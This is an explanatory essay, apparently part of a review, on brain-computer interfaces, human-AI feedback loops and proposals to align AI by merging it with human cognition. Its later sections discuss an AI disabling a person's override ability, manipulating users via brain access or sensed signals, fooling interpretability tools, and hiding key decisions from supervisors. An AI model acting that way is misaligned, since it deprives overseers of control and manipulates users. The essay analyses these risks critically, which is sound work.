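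Researchers could directly test how much a user contributes by replacing the decoded signal in some trials with a recording from a trial that had a different target, then counting how often the system still reached the correct target. If success fell to chance, the user had been choosing the target, however much the machine helped to reach it. If success hardly fell, the machine had been getting the target from another source.

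## Evidence that a closed loop can change judgement, preference or sense of self

Replacing the decoded signal with a recording can show whether a user chose the target, but not whether they would have chosen it before they started using the system. The merge claim depends on the assumption that they would have. Testing this properly requires measuring what people like, believe or feel sure of before and after they spend time in a loop. Researchers have done this with brain scanners, simple judgement tasks and chatbots, but the evidence on people who live with brain implants comes mostly from interviews.

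### Rewarding a brain pattern without saying what it means

Decoded neurofeedback trains people to produce a particular pattern of brain activity. It usually uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity slowly and indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The review *Neurofeedback interventions for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders* divides the method into two steps. Researchers first build a decoder for a mental state, then give people feedback on how closely their brain activity matches that state.

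Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used the method to change how much people liked certain faces:

1. Participants rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. For each person, the researchers picked 15 faces with neutral ratings for training and another 15 neutral faces to leave out of it.
2. Participants rated faces again in the scanner. The researchers used these scans to fit a decoder that estimated a person's rating from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain.
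3. On each of three training days, participants repeatedly saw one of the training faces and then tried to "somehow" regulate their brain activity so as to enlarge a green disk. A larger disk earned them more money. Nobody told them what determined its size.
4. For 12 participants, the disk grew when the decoder estimated a high rating. For another 12, it grew when the estimate was low.
5. Twenty minutes after training ended, everyone rated the faces again.

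If the decoder estimated a rating of 8 from someone's brain activity, for example, a person in one group would see a large disk and a person in the other would see a small one. The decoder never changed during training, so the person did all the adapting, as monkeys do when they learn a fixed decoder.

Ratings of the training faces rose in the group rewarded for high estimates and fell in the group rewarded for low ones. Based on the published test statistics, the average change was about 1.4 times the spread of individual changes in the upward group and about 1.0 times in the downward group. These effects are large, but with only 12 people per group they could easily be overestimates. Ratings of the faces left out of training did not change significantly. Neither did ratings in a group of six who saw the same faces without neurofeedback.

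The most convincing evidence is that the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions. Both groups had the same instructions and earned about the same amount, so familiarity with the faces or a pleasant association with money cannot explain why one group came to like them more and the other less. People whose cingulate activity shifted further also tended to change their ratings more (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). Some of that correlation reflects the difference between the groups. When Shibata and colleagues removed the group difference, the correlation was 0.57, so the shift in activity accounted for about a third of the variation between people.

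In interviews afterwards, no participant showed any understanding of what the disk had measured. After the researchers explained the experiment, participants did no better than chance at guessing which group they had been in. But with 12 people in a group, at least ten would have had to guess correctly to beat chance convincingly, so a few could have had a vague suspicion. That seems unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

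People in a closed loop can pursue one unchanging goal, in this case a bigger disk, while their liking for something else, here faces, changes as a side effect. However, participants initially had no feelings about the faces, and the researchers measured ratings, not choices in which participants had something to lose. The researchers also deliberately picked the direction of change, so a system would not necessarily cause such changes by accident.

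### Changing confidence but not accuracy

Cortese, Amano and colleagues tried to change how sure people felt in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016). Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Seventeen people did this in the scanner, and ten went on to neurofeedback. The other seven either did not return or could not continue because the decoder did not estimate confidence well enough from their brain activity.

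Each of the ten participants had two days of training towards high confidence and two towards low confidence, a week apart. Half started with the upward training. Confidence rose in nine of the ten after upward training and fell in seven after downward training. In the first week, upward training raised confidence by about 0.4 points. Downward training had roughly 40 per cent as much effect, and both kinds had much weaker effects in the second week. Accuracy did not change.

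There is good evidence that the method can raise confidence, but only weak evidence that it can lower it. Chance alone would produce seven or more successes in ten about 17 per cent of the time. The average decrease was only just significant in a one-sided test, after Cortese and colleagues had scaled up the second-week results to compensate for their weakness. Five people correctly guessed which direction they had trained in first, four guessed incorrectly, and the tenth answer could not be counted.

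The researchers estimated that almost all of the initial change in confidence remained a week later, so the effect is probably more than a passing mood. It also matters for interfaces that learn from their users' approval. The man with ALS who used a speech implant at home trained his decoder by marking sentences as correct. If an interface made its user more confident but no more accurate, the user would approve more wrong sentences, and the decoder would learn from them. Nobody has shown that a speech interface has this effect, but if one did, a researcher who looked only at the user's ratings would mistake it for an improvement.

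### How well the neurofeedback results hold up

Few laboratories have the equipment and expertise for these experiments. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* combines data from five studies, including the ones on faces and confidence, with just over 60 participants in total. It describes the neural mechanism as still elusive, though reinforcement learning is a plausible candidate.

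Neurofeedback might work as a placebo. In *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* (Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), 25 healthy people tried to control activity in two brain regions over six sessions. Their performance influenced their mood through how successful they felt, and the researchers found no training effects. The study used ordinary neurofeedback, which is based on a region's overall activity rather than a decoded pattern. Feeling successful is also a poor explanation for Shibata's result, because both groups received similar rewards and their ratings moved in opposite directions. But it could easily explain a study in which everyone trains in the same direction and feels better afterwards.

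Later experiments have mostly tried other targets and used stricter blinding. *Conducting Decoded Neurofeedback Studies*, a guide to the method, explains that participants receive no strategy to follow, so researchers can keep both them and the experimenters unaware of what the training is for. Berman, Cushing and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback*, did this with 16 people and a brain pattern associated with pain. They had predicted that one group would learn to raise the pattern and the other to lower it, but claim success only for lowering it. The better people did in training, the more their later ratings of painful heat reflected it. This partly supports the idea that training a pattern can change an experience, although a correlation in 16 people leaves room for other explanations.

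In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues worked with people who feared at least two kinds of animal. The software rewarded brain activity resembling the pattern for one animal and left the other as a comparison. The researchers had planned for 30 people but could analyse only 18 because of the pandemic. The response of the amygdala, a region involved in reacting to threats, fell for the treated animal but not for the comparison.

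Yet Cushing and colleagues had predicted that people's reported fear would stay the same, because it had done so in an earlier study. A brain response can evidently change without a matching change in what people say they feel, so a smaller amygdala response is not enough to show that someone's evaluation of spiders has changed. People also need to know very little for the training to work. Participants reported thinking about family, doing mental arithmetic or concentrating on their breath, and none reported thinking about either animal. The researchers had built the decoder from the brain scans of other people, who were not afraid.

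Participants sometimes come close to identifying what is being trained. *Improving interference control without conflict exposure* describes double-blind training of the ability to ignore distractions. Participants said that holding their attention and imagining new things had raised their scores, which is close to the ability the researchers were training. Some learning that looks unconscious may be people discovering a strategy that works.

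*Neurofeedback*, a paper on potential abuse and regulation, cites the experiments on faces and confidence as evidence that the method can alter mental functions precisely. The experiments support precision, since ratings of neutral faces not used in the training did not change, and accuracy stayed the same when confidence changed. They are weaker evidence of how large or lasting such changes could become. *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure*, by Chiba, Ide and colleagues, sets out plans for a placebo-controlled trial in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, which may provide a larger test.

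### Learning a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) changed people's judgements by showing them an AI's answers, without using a brain scanner. In experiments with 1,401 participants in all, they traced a bias from people to a machine and then to other people.

In one task, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A group of 50 people called 53 per cent of all the sets sad, a slight bias. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it called 65 per cent of new sets sad.

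The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If people's answers were random except that 53 per cent were "sad", the faces would not help predict them, and the best prediction would be "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, it always predicted "sad". When they trained it on nearly correct labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. A decoder that retrains on a user's inconsistent choices could exaggerate a small tendency for the same reason.

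A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad. In their first answers during these trials, they called an average of 56.3 per cent sad, and 61.4 per cent in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they were not just copying.

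Other groups had a human partner, or a partner that the researchers had mislabelled:

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought it was | Rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points | How often participants switched when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

People switched about a third of the time when they thought the partner was an AI, whoever had actually supplied the answers. What they learned over time depended more on the answers themselves than on who they thought had given them. The human partners were less biased than the network to begin with, so participants had less bias to pick up from them. The experiment does not show that people would learn more from an AI than from an equally biased and consistent person.

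Glickman and Sharot also tested whether a better machine would improve people's judgement. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 points. With the biased algorithm, people's own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When other groups spent five blocks with a single algorithm, the bias reached 5 points and accuracy improved by 3.6 points.

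People learn from a machine both when it is right and when it is wrong, and this is often a good thing. But participants were not fully aware of the influence. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, while the researchers measured equal influence from both.

A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of financial managers, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Before seeing these images, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32 per cent of trials, and afterwards in 38 per cent. Choices hardly changed among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

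All of these are changes in judgement, not in what people wanted. In the tasks with faces and dots, participants earned a bonus for doing well, so it made sense to learn from the AI if they believed it was better than they were. The researchers did not test whether the changes lasted. They could tell improvement from harm in those two tasks because each had a right answer. There is no right answer for how much someone should like a face, so if a machine changed how much people liked one, researchers would have no comparable standard for judging the change.

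### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues covertly

The best test so far suggests that months with a persuasive chatbot do little to change people's political views, even if a few hundred trials can shift how they see faces. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

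The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger because they assign people to persuasive conversations, which a chatbot cannot force anyone to have.

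Covertness probably doesn't explain the chatbot's weak effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce the effect, but removing facts and reasoned argument did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. A conversation devoted to one policy has room for a lot of information, while a chatbot that has to wait for the policy to come up may get only a few sentences in, especially with someone who uses it for recipes and spreadsheets. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect presumably had less time to fade.

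This is strong evidence against the idea that any long exposure to a biased machine will gradually remake a person's views. It is less informative about a close coupling with the brain, because the chatbot did not read brain activity and could argue only when its user raised the subject, whereas a loop like the one in the face experiment gives feedback on every trial.

The studies also differed in how strongly people held their initial views. Shibata's participants had no feelings about the faces they saw, and Glickman and Sharot's had half a second to form an impression of theirs. Political opinions usually have a firmer basis. It seems likely that loops change weakly held evaluations much more easily than strong ones. If so, they are less of a worry for people's deepest commitments than for everyday choices, such as how to phrase a reply, where people often have no firm preference until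 they see a suggestion.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against opinions they had chosen. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. People did not learn about this until halfway through. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

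It is too early to conclude that reading the body made the chatbot more persuasive, because when the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instructions about inferring the person's state. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, and that change in style might have persuaded people regardless of the measurements. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate would help show whether the measurements themselves mattered. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after each conversation, not weeks later, so it does not show whether any change lasted.

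After participants learned about the sensing, they no longer rated the chatbot much more persuasive when it had the measurements. But Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect on participants' opinions had shrunk, although 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate change. As with the biased algorithm, how influenced people felt seemed to be a poor guide to how far their opinions had moved.

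Users may prefer a machine that worsens their judgement. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues on chatbots that flatter users or agree with them too readily. These chatbots' replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but also made them trust and prefer the chatbot more. A system that adapted to its users' approval would therefore tend to keep giving such replies, even if nobody had intended to change anyone's mind.

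### Feeling more or less like oneself

People who live with brain devices have far more exposure than anyone in these experiments, but researchers have mostly asked them how living with one feels. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews with the first six people to try an implant that predicted epileptic seizures and warned them. The implant did not act on the brain, and the person decided how to respond to its warnings.

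Four of the six people interviewed felt more in control of their daily lives. One of those four also described being fused with the device and having a new identity after the operation. The interviews suggest that such an implant can leave some people estranged from themselves even when it works. According to the paper, findings from six people cannot be generalised. They do show, however, that a device can affect someone's sense of self just by giving them information about their own brain.

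More people have had deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electric pulses to treat Parkinson's disease or severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The interview studies described here did not examine stimulation that adapts to the patient's brain activity, so they are better evidence about living with an implant than about co-adaptation. *Becoming more oneself* found no alienation from the device among its interviewees with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One compared the device to an artificial hip that its owner forgets about. The same paper cites an earlier study of 29 people with Parkinson's disease, in which six reflected on how the device related to their body and three had trouble accepting it. One of the three came to accept it after making an artwork from her chest X-ray.

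In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, patients generally felt closer to who they had been before the disease. One happily called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. The paper cites other research in which patients felt that they had lost their true selves or become machines.

Patients' reports count as evidence about their sense of self, because that sense depends partly on how things feel to them. If a patient says that she feels like herself again, a brain scan can't prove her wrong. But she can feel like herself and still want different things than she did before treatment. If her illness had made her anxious and withdrawn, she might reasonably regard the new wishes as her real ones. Another patient might change in ways she would once have objected to and feel just as much herself, because she would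 be judging the change by her new standards.

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases through interviews alone. They would need to record people's preferences before implantation, ideally through choices with real consequences, and repeat the same choices later with the device on and off. Relatives' opinions would help, though relatives have their own preferences about who the patient should be. Researchers would still need to interpret any measured changes, since the illness, relief from it and years of ordinary life can all change what someone wants.

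### Networks that learn what to stimulate

Decoded neurofeedback changes the brain only through the person's own efforts, whereas a device that stimulates the brain could act on it directly. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) proposed combining stimulation with machine learning, using artificial neural networks to read brain activity and calculate what stimulation to send back. Rao's main example was restoring movement after a stroke or spinal cord injury, but he also suggested connecting areas involved in emotion, helping people recover or unlearn memories, and adding to the brain's knowledge and skills. At the time, nobody had validated such a device in animals or people.

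*Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) tested the idea in a computer simulation of the brain areas that control grasping. The design uses two networks:

- An emulator learns to predict what will happen, such as how well the hand will grasp, from the current brain activity and the stimulation.
- An agent uses those predictions to learn which stimulation gives the best result.

The emulator is necessary because nobody can specify in advance how a particular brain will respond to a pulse. The brain's responses change as it adapts to the stimulation, so both networks have to keep learning. The brain and the machine co-adapt, with the machine's output going straight into the brain. The simulation shows that the two networks can be trained together and can cope with some changes in the simulated brain, but it provides no evidence about how a living brain would respond.

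The agent measures how the brain responds to stimulation and chooses whatever improves its own objective. The machine in the mouse game used much the same method to steer volunteers towards its own optimum. With grasping, a therapist can see whether the hand closes around the cup, and the patient can say whether they wanted it to.

When stimulation targets emotion, the obvious objective is the patient's own report of feeling better, but the stimulation could raise that score by changing how the patient judges their feelings. In Cortese's experiment, people's confidence rose while their performance did not change, which makes this more than a theoretical worry. A patient and doctor could guard against it by agreeing beforehand on other signs of recovery, such as going back to work or seeing friends, and by checking whether the patient still endorses the treatment after a period without stimulation.

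## Proposals to align AI by merging it with human cognition

Rao's co-processor would restore a lost function, such as grasping, and a therapist could check whether it had worked. People who propose merging with AI hope that an interface will keep a machine acting on its user's behalf, even if the machine is far more capable than the user. It is less obvious how anyone would check that.

They also mean several different things by it. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, collects arguments on both sides and passes on a useful division from 2021 between three ways an interface might help:

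- Enhancement: the interface makes people more capable, so they can keep up with AI or solve the alignment problem themselves.
- Merge: the interface joins a person and an AI so closely that they act as one system.
- Alignment aid: researchers use brain data to train or check an AI that remains a separate machine.

Only merging is supposed to leave the AI with no aims apart from the person's. But people who argue for merging often cite the benefits of enhancement, which could be real even if the AI kept aims of its own.

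### Musk's argument from bandwidth

The fullest account of what Elon Musk wanted from Neuralink is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay Tim Urban wrote for Wait But Why in 2017 after interviewing Musk. Urban pictures the mind in layers. The limbic system produces urges such as hunger, the cortex does most of the thinking, and a whole-brain interface connected to an AI would add a third layer. Musk expects the AI's contributions to feel like the user's own, just as hungry people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". If the AI solved a problem, users would feel that they had solved it, and if it objected to a plan, they would feel torn.

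Musk's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People send information to machines very slowly, for example with two thumbs on a phone.
2. Over such a slow link an AI can't integrate with its user, so it will "just go by itself".
3. The more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people.
4. A much faster link would make it part of the person, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system.

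Musk has a point about slow links, because a machine that gets frequent reactions from its user has less to guess. The argument that a fast link leads to shared aims is much weaker. Two chess players see each other's moves immediately and still both want to win. In Chasnov's mouse game, a machine that responded to every movement still led people to its own optimum. A feeling of unity wouldn't show that the aims were shared either, because Wen's students sometimes felt more in control when a computer was ignoring some of their key presses. Urban wrote that it made sense to him one night that the AI would simply be him, but he couldn't explain the idea to a friend the next day.

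niplav calls the comparison with the limbic system leaky, because the brain's layers are not well described as a smarter and a less smart optimiser with different goals. They developed together in one body and survive or die together, which is not true of a person and an AI that a company trained. The cortex also often overrules the limbic system, as when someone on a diet ignores their hunger. People call this self-control because they side with the cortex. An AI in the cortex's position would sometimes overrule the person's considered judgement, and on Musk's account that would feel like self-control too.

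Musk also makes a separate argument for spreading power widely. He imagines billions of people, each with an AI extension, making decisions about the future collectively. Urban adds that if everyone is Superman, no single Superman can do much harm. This works only if each person controls their own share of the AI. An interface might help with that, but so might ordinary software that many people can run. If a few companies supplied all the interfaces, a flaw in one product could affect many people at once.

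Neuralink's present devices do something far simpler. Vance's *The Merge*, a story for *LIFE* magazine, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who received his implant in January 2024 after eight years of paralysis from the neck down. The implant sends Arbaugh's intentions to a computer so that he can move a cursor, though Vance writes of AI fused into his brain. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators. In January 2026, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* still described Neuralink's users as people with paralysis or ALS.

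### Altman's argument from conflict

The best-known rival argument is Sam Altman's. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that two species will have conflict if both want to be the dominant one. He therefore thought a merge was probably the best case, with people and AI on one team whose members care about each other. He was open to different methods. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or they might "all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

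Altman believed that the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people did, social media feeds determining how they felt, and people improving the algorithms in turn. This is a fair description of co-adaptation, but it does little to support merging. He said the feeds were so effective that he became addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist, and that the algorithms optimised for what their creators told them to. Years of close coupling had therefore not aligned the feeds with their users' interests. Altman allowed for this by saying that people still had to work out "what a successful merge looks like".

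His argument depends on coupling producing shared aims, but the essay doesn't explain how it would. If people and AI already had the same aims, they would have much less to fight over, whether or not they were connected. Even then, they might not share the work fairly. In Madduri's game, the user and the decoder have the same goal for the cursor's position, but a decoder that can predict the user's response leaves more of the effort to the user.

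The better defence of merging is that the alternatives look bad. A post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Someone who thinks superhuman AI is coming regardless could reasonably prefer an imperfect link with it to none. This defence presents merging as a gamble worth taking, which is a weaker claim than that merging aligns AI, and it holds only if the interface is ready in time.

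Altman has since sounded more cautious about both brain interfaces and AI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he said that he would not sew anything to his brain and perhaps wanted a "read-only" interface. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable AI may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Interfaces that enhanced people might therefore raise the limits, but a company would still have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

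Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, is the most direct attempt to build what the essay described. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. Its founders want to use ultrasound to record from far more of the brain than electrodes can reach. Ultrasound penetrates many centimetres and can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Proteins inside the neurons would make their activity easier to detect, but the company has not disclosed how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, and reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work will probably take many years. Medical trials would come first, as at Neuralink.

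The reasons given for Merge Labs are mostly about usefulness. Blania wants AI to help people be more creative and understand more. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that people benefit whenever they gain a more direct way to express intent, and that such interfaces will need AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and cope with noisy signals. This describes a very good adaptive decoder, which would have the usual weakness that its intention labels are its own guesses. As in speech interfaces, its output would depend less on the signal as its guesses improved.

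### Conduit and the ten-second thought

A more detailed picture of daily life with such a system comes from Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Naomi Bashkansky had just joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain recordings from outside the skull into text. The essay imagines three stages:

- In 2027, a user wearing a headband looks over the work of an AI agent. Every ten seconds the decoder turns their vague thoughts into written instructions and sends them off automatically.
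- By 2030, AI companies train their models to take in the encoded brain signals directly, without converting them to text. This lets the user convey things that are hard to describe, such as mental images.
- By 2035, the interface also writes to the brain, and the AI feels like another limb.

Bashkansky calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible. At present, a user who finds a chart confusing has to notice the confusion, work out its cause and type a request. In the 2027 scene, the agent relabels the chart when the labels puzzle the user. Bashkansky argues that this doesn't require perfect decoding, just as a phone can place a car on the right street by combining a noisy GPS signal with a map.

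When the signal is poor, a navigation app relies on the assumption that cars stay on roads, so it can wrongly place a driver who has turned into a field on the nearest road. Conduit's decoder would similarly rely on information about language and about "the kinds of things I might say". It would therefore be least reliable when the user wanted to say something unusual, as with the language model that ranked "bed" above "Ned".

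Automatic sending makes this worse. In the same scene, the user makes coffee and briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent decides that an updated chart might be useful for the conversation and starts making one. It has to guess both what the user was thinking and what they would want done. Suppose, using invented figures, that each guess were right 90 per cent of the time. Both would then be right 81 per cent of the time, and one instruction every ten seconds would lead to about 68 mistaken tasks an hour. Many thoughts would not lead to a task, but small error rates add up quickly when nobody approves each instruction. Kunz's experiments with inner speech have already shown that an implant can pick up words people use to think but do not mean to send.

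The 2027 version has a good safeguard because the user can read what the decoder sent. The 2030 version would carry the richest thoughts, but it would send encoded signals straight to the AI and so remove the easiest way of checking them. A user who got the wrong result could not easily tell whether the decoder had misread them, the AI had misunderstood, or they had been thinking of something else.

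Conduit's evidence so far concerns similarity of meaning. Bashkansky reports that the match between predicted and actual text, measured in the model's internal representation, rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each tenfold increase in recordings brings the same improvement. This trend is encouraging for the engineering, but similarity may not be the measure that matters most for control. A similarity score might well rate "delete the old chart" and "don't delete the old chart" as close because they are about the same thing, even though they are opposite instructions.

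### Cyborgism, which needs no implant

*Cyborgism* does not need the hardware and describes more clearly how people and AI would work together. It concerns raw language models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet turned into assistants. Such a model drifts off topic and continues the same passage in very different ways. *Cyborgism* proposes using these tendencies, which most developers treat as faults, to generate ideas, while a person supplies the purpose that the model lacks.

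The main example is Loom, a program that displays the model's continuations as a branching tree. A researcher reads several, discards those that have gone wrong and continues from a promising one. With practice, the researcher learns how the model tends to respond and gets better at steering it. The plan was to use such partnerships to make progress on alignment before anyone built a dangerous autonomous agent.

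If only one partner has goals, the partners' goals can't conflict. This explains why the pair would act as one much better than bandwidth does. But it depends on the model having no goals, and *Cyborgism* itself warns that training a model to be a reliable assistant makes it more goal-directed. Bashkansky's headband would steer Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which delegates work to other agents without being asked. That is close to the arrangement *Cyborgism* was meant to avoid. A team can still work with a raw model today, but it must accept that other people's agents may do more.

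Aligning AI by merging it with human cognition also depends on the person really being in charge. Choosing one of four continuations gives the model 2 bits of guidance, perhaps for a hundred words of text. That might be enough, since an editor can shape a magazine by only accepting or rejecting drafts. But the editor sees only what the writers send in, and may start to think like them after many rounds. Glickman and Sharot's volunteers picked up a biased machine's bias and showed it even before seeing the machine's next answer.

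NicholasKees, defending the proposal in an online discussion, agrees that being able to say whether a person retains control is critical, but asks whether cyborgs are any more worrying in this respect than other systems with a human in the loop. They probably aren't, and control is easier to study in Loom than in an implant. As in the test with replayed brain signals, researchers could replace some users' choices of branch with random ones and see whether independent readers could distinguish the resulting work from that of users whose choices were kept.

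### What would be joined to what

niplav found no clear public account, outside cyborgism, of how merging would work, and thought it worrying that a company had been built on the idea. niplav therefore came up with three possible accounts.

One proposal is to use the person's values as input. The AI presents possible outcomes, the interface records how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI pursues the outcomes rated most desirable. Reading the person's ultimate values directly from the brain would be better still, but niplav doubts that the brain stores these separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. Even the planning areas in Ferrea's monkeys reflected a learned aim better than the target itself.

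Another proposal is to use human thinking for the riskiest part of the AI's work. If a misaligned system would do the most damage through long-term planning, people with interfaces could do the planning and leave the AI with short tasks. This proposal is at least specific, but it would be slow, and a company that let its AI plan for itself would have an advantage.

The last is to let the person override the AI's actions. But an AI that is trying to maximise something the person does not want has a reason to remove that ability. niplav concludes that such a merger helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser of this kind.

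This creates a dilemma for the whole idea, because an aligned AI does not need a merger and a misaligned one should not have access to anybody's brain. The dilemma is a good reply to Musk, who worried about AI turning on people. It is less convincing for an AI that broadly tries to help but often misunderstands, which is how most people experience today's assistants. More information about what the user wants would improve such a system, even with no conflict to resolve. niplav explicitly assumes from the start that AI systems are maximisers.

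Access to the brain is the more alarming half of the dilemma, because people have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain to resist hostile signals sent directly to its neurons. niplav thinks an AI that could write to the nervous system might take over a person and use them to gain more computing power. Urban, who favours the technology, similarly fears that human hackers might change someone's vote without the person knowing.

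A read-only interface, like the one Altman said he might want, would block this route, but the AI could still influence the user through what they see and hear. The steering machine in the mouse game needed only a bar on a screen and a measurement of how people responded to it, and a brain recording might measure those responses better. niplav adds that an AI could mislead even someone inspecting its inner workings, if it knew enough about the inspection tools to control what they displayed.

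### Slow people and rich signals

Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per letter, because readers can predict so much of it. A person talking at 150 words a minute therefore conveys roughly 12 bits a second, leaving aside tone of voice. The man with ALS who used his speech implant at home conveyed about 5. An implant with 1,024 electrodes would collect about 51,000 bits a second if it recorded, fifty times a second, whether each electrode had picked up a pulse.

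Nearly all of that extra data would be unrelated to what the user wanted to tell the machine. People also have to decide what they want, and many can speak roughly as fast as they can decide. If so, a faster link would be idle much of the time. This is a strong objection to the idea that typing with thumbs is the main obstacle, since people can already dictate to a computer.

Supporters can reply that counting only deliberate output ignores how much more a machine could learn by detecting thoughts and reactions people don't express. Someone reading a draft may be bored by one paragraph, doubtful about another and reminded of a better example by a third, but type only "make it shorter". *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants thought the text and images people produce capture only a tiny fraction of their intentions, thought processes and values.

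As with inner speech, though, the person would not have chosen to send much of this. Most people would be appalled if an assistant acted on a flash of irritation with a colleague. Richer signals could therefore help a machine ask a better question or detect a mistake, but they are a poor substitute for instructions.

The hardware is also far from capturing all of a person's thinking. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, and argues that this is enough to control a cursor but not to read thoughts, which are spread across the whole brain. The company is developing ultrasound that works through the skull, and in June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. Blood flow lags neural activity by seconds, so a device that measures it might detect what someone was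 thinking about but would be slow to detect a change of mind.

Counting bits can also mislead because a signal that carries little information can matter a great deal. A driver who brakes in time sends the car very little information, but braking may be the most important thing they do all day. Keeping control of an AI may depend less on how much people can tell it than on whether they notice when to stop it. A button is fast enough for stopping it, but people lack knowledge of what the AI is doing, and a better channel for sending it information does not provide that knowledge.

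### An AI that works too fast to follow

Urban pointed out to Musk that even a person with a whole-brain interface would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct" and asked what other direction anyone would choose.

niplav's answer is that an interface gives people a fixed advantage while AI keeps improving. Suppose a supervisor can check one in ten of an AI's important decisions, and an interface doubles that to one in five. When the AI becomes twice as fast, the supervisor is back to one in ten. Even an interface that made people ten times better at supervision would lose its advantage after a little over three doublings.

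Merged systems are also hard to keep merged. When an AI is weaker than its user, connecting the two helps both. Once the AI is stronger at most parts of a task, the person slows it down, and a competitor can get ahead by leaving people out. An AI may also come to use concepts that take a long time to translate into human ones. A company that valued human control would then have to work more slowly, and might not be able to sustain that for long.

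A supervisor doesn't have to follow every step. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing what most of the surgeon's movements are for. niplav grants that someone with an interface might find it easier to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot undesirable thoughts. People could also concentrate on a few decisions that are hard to reverse, but somebody or something has to identify those decisions, and a misaligned AI would have an incentive to hide them.

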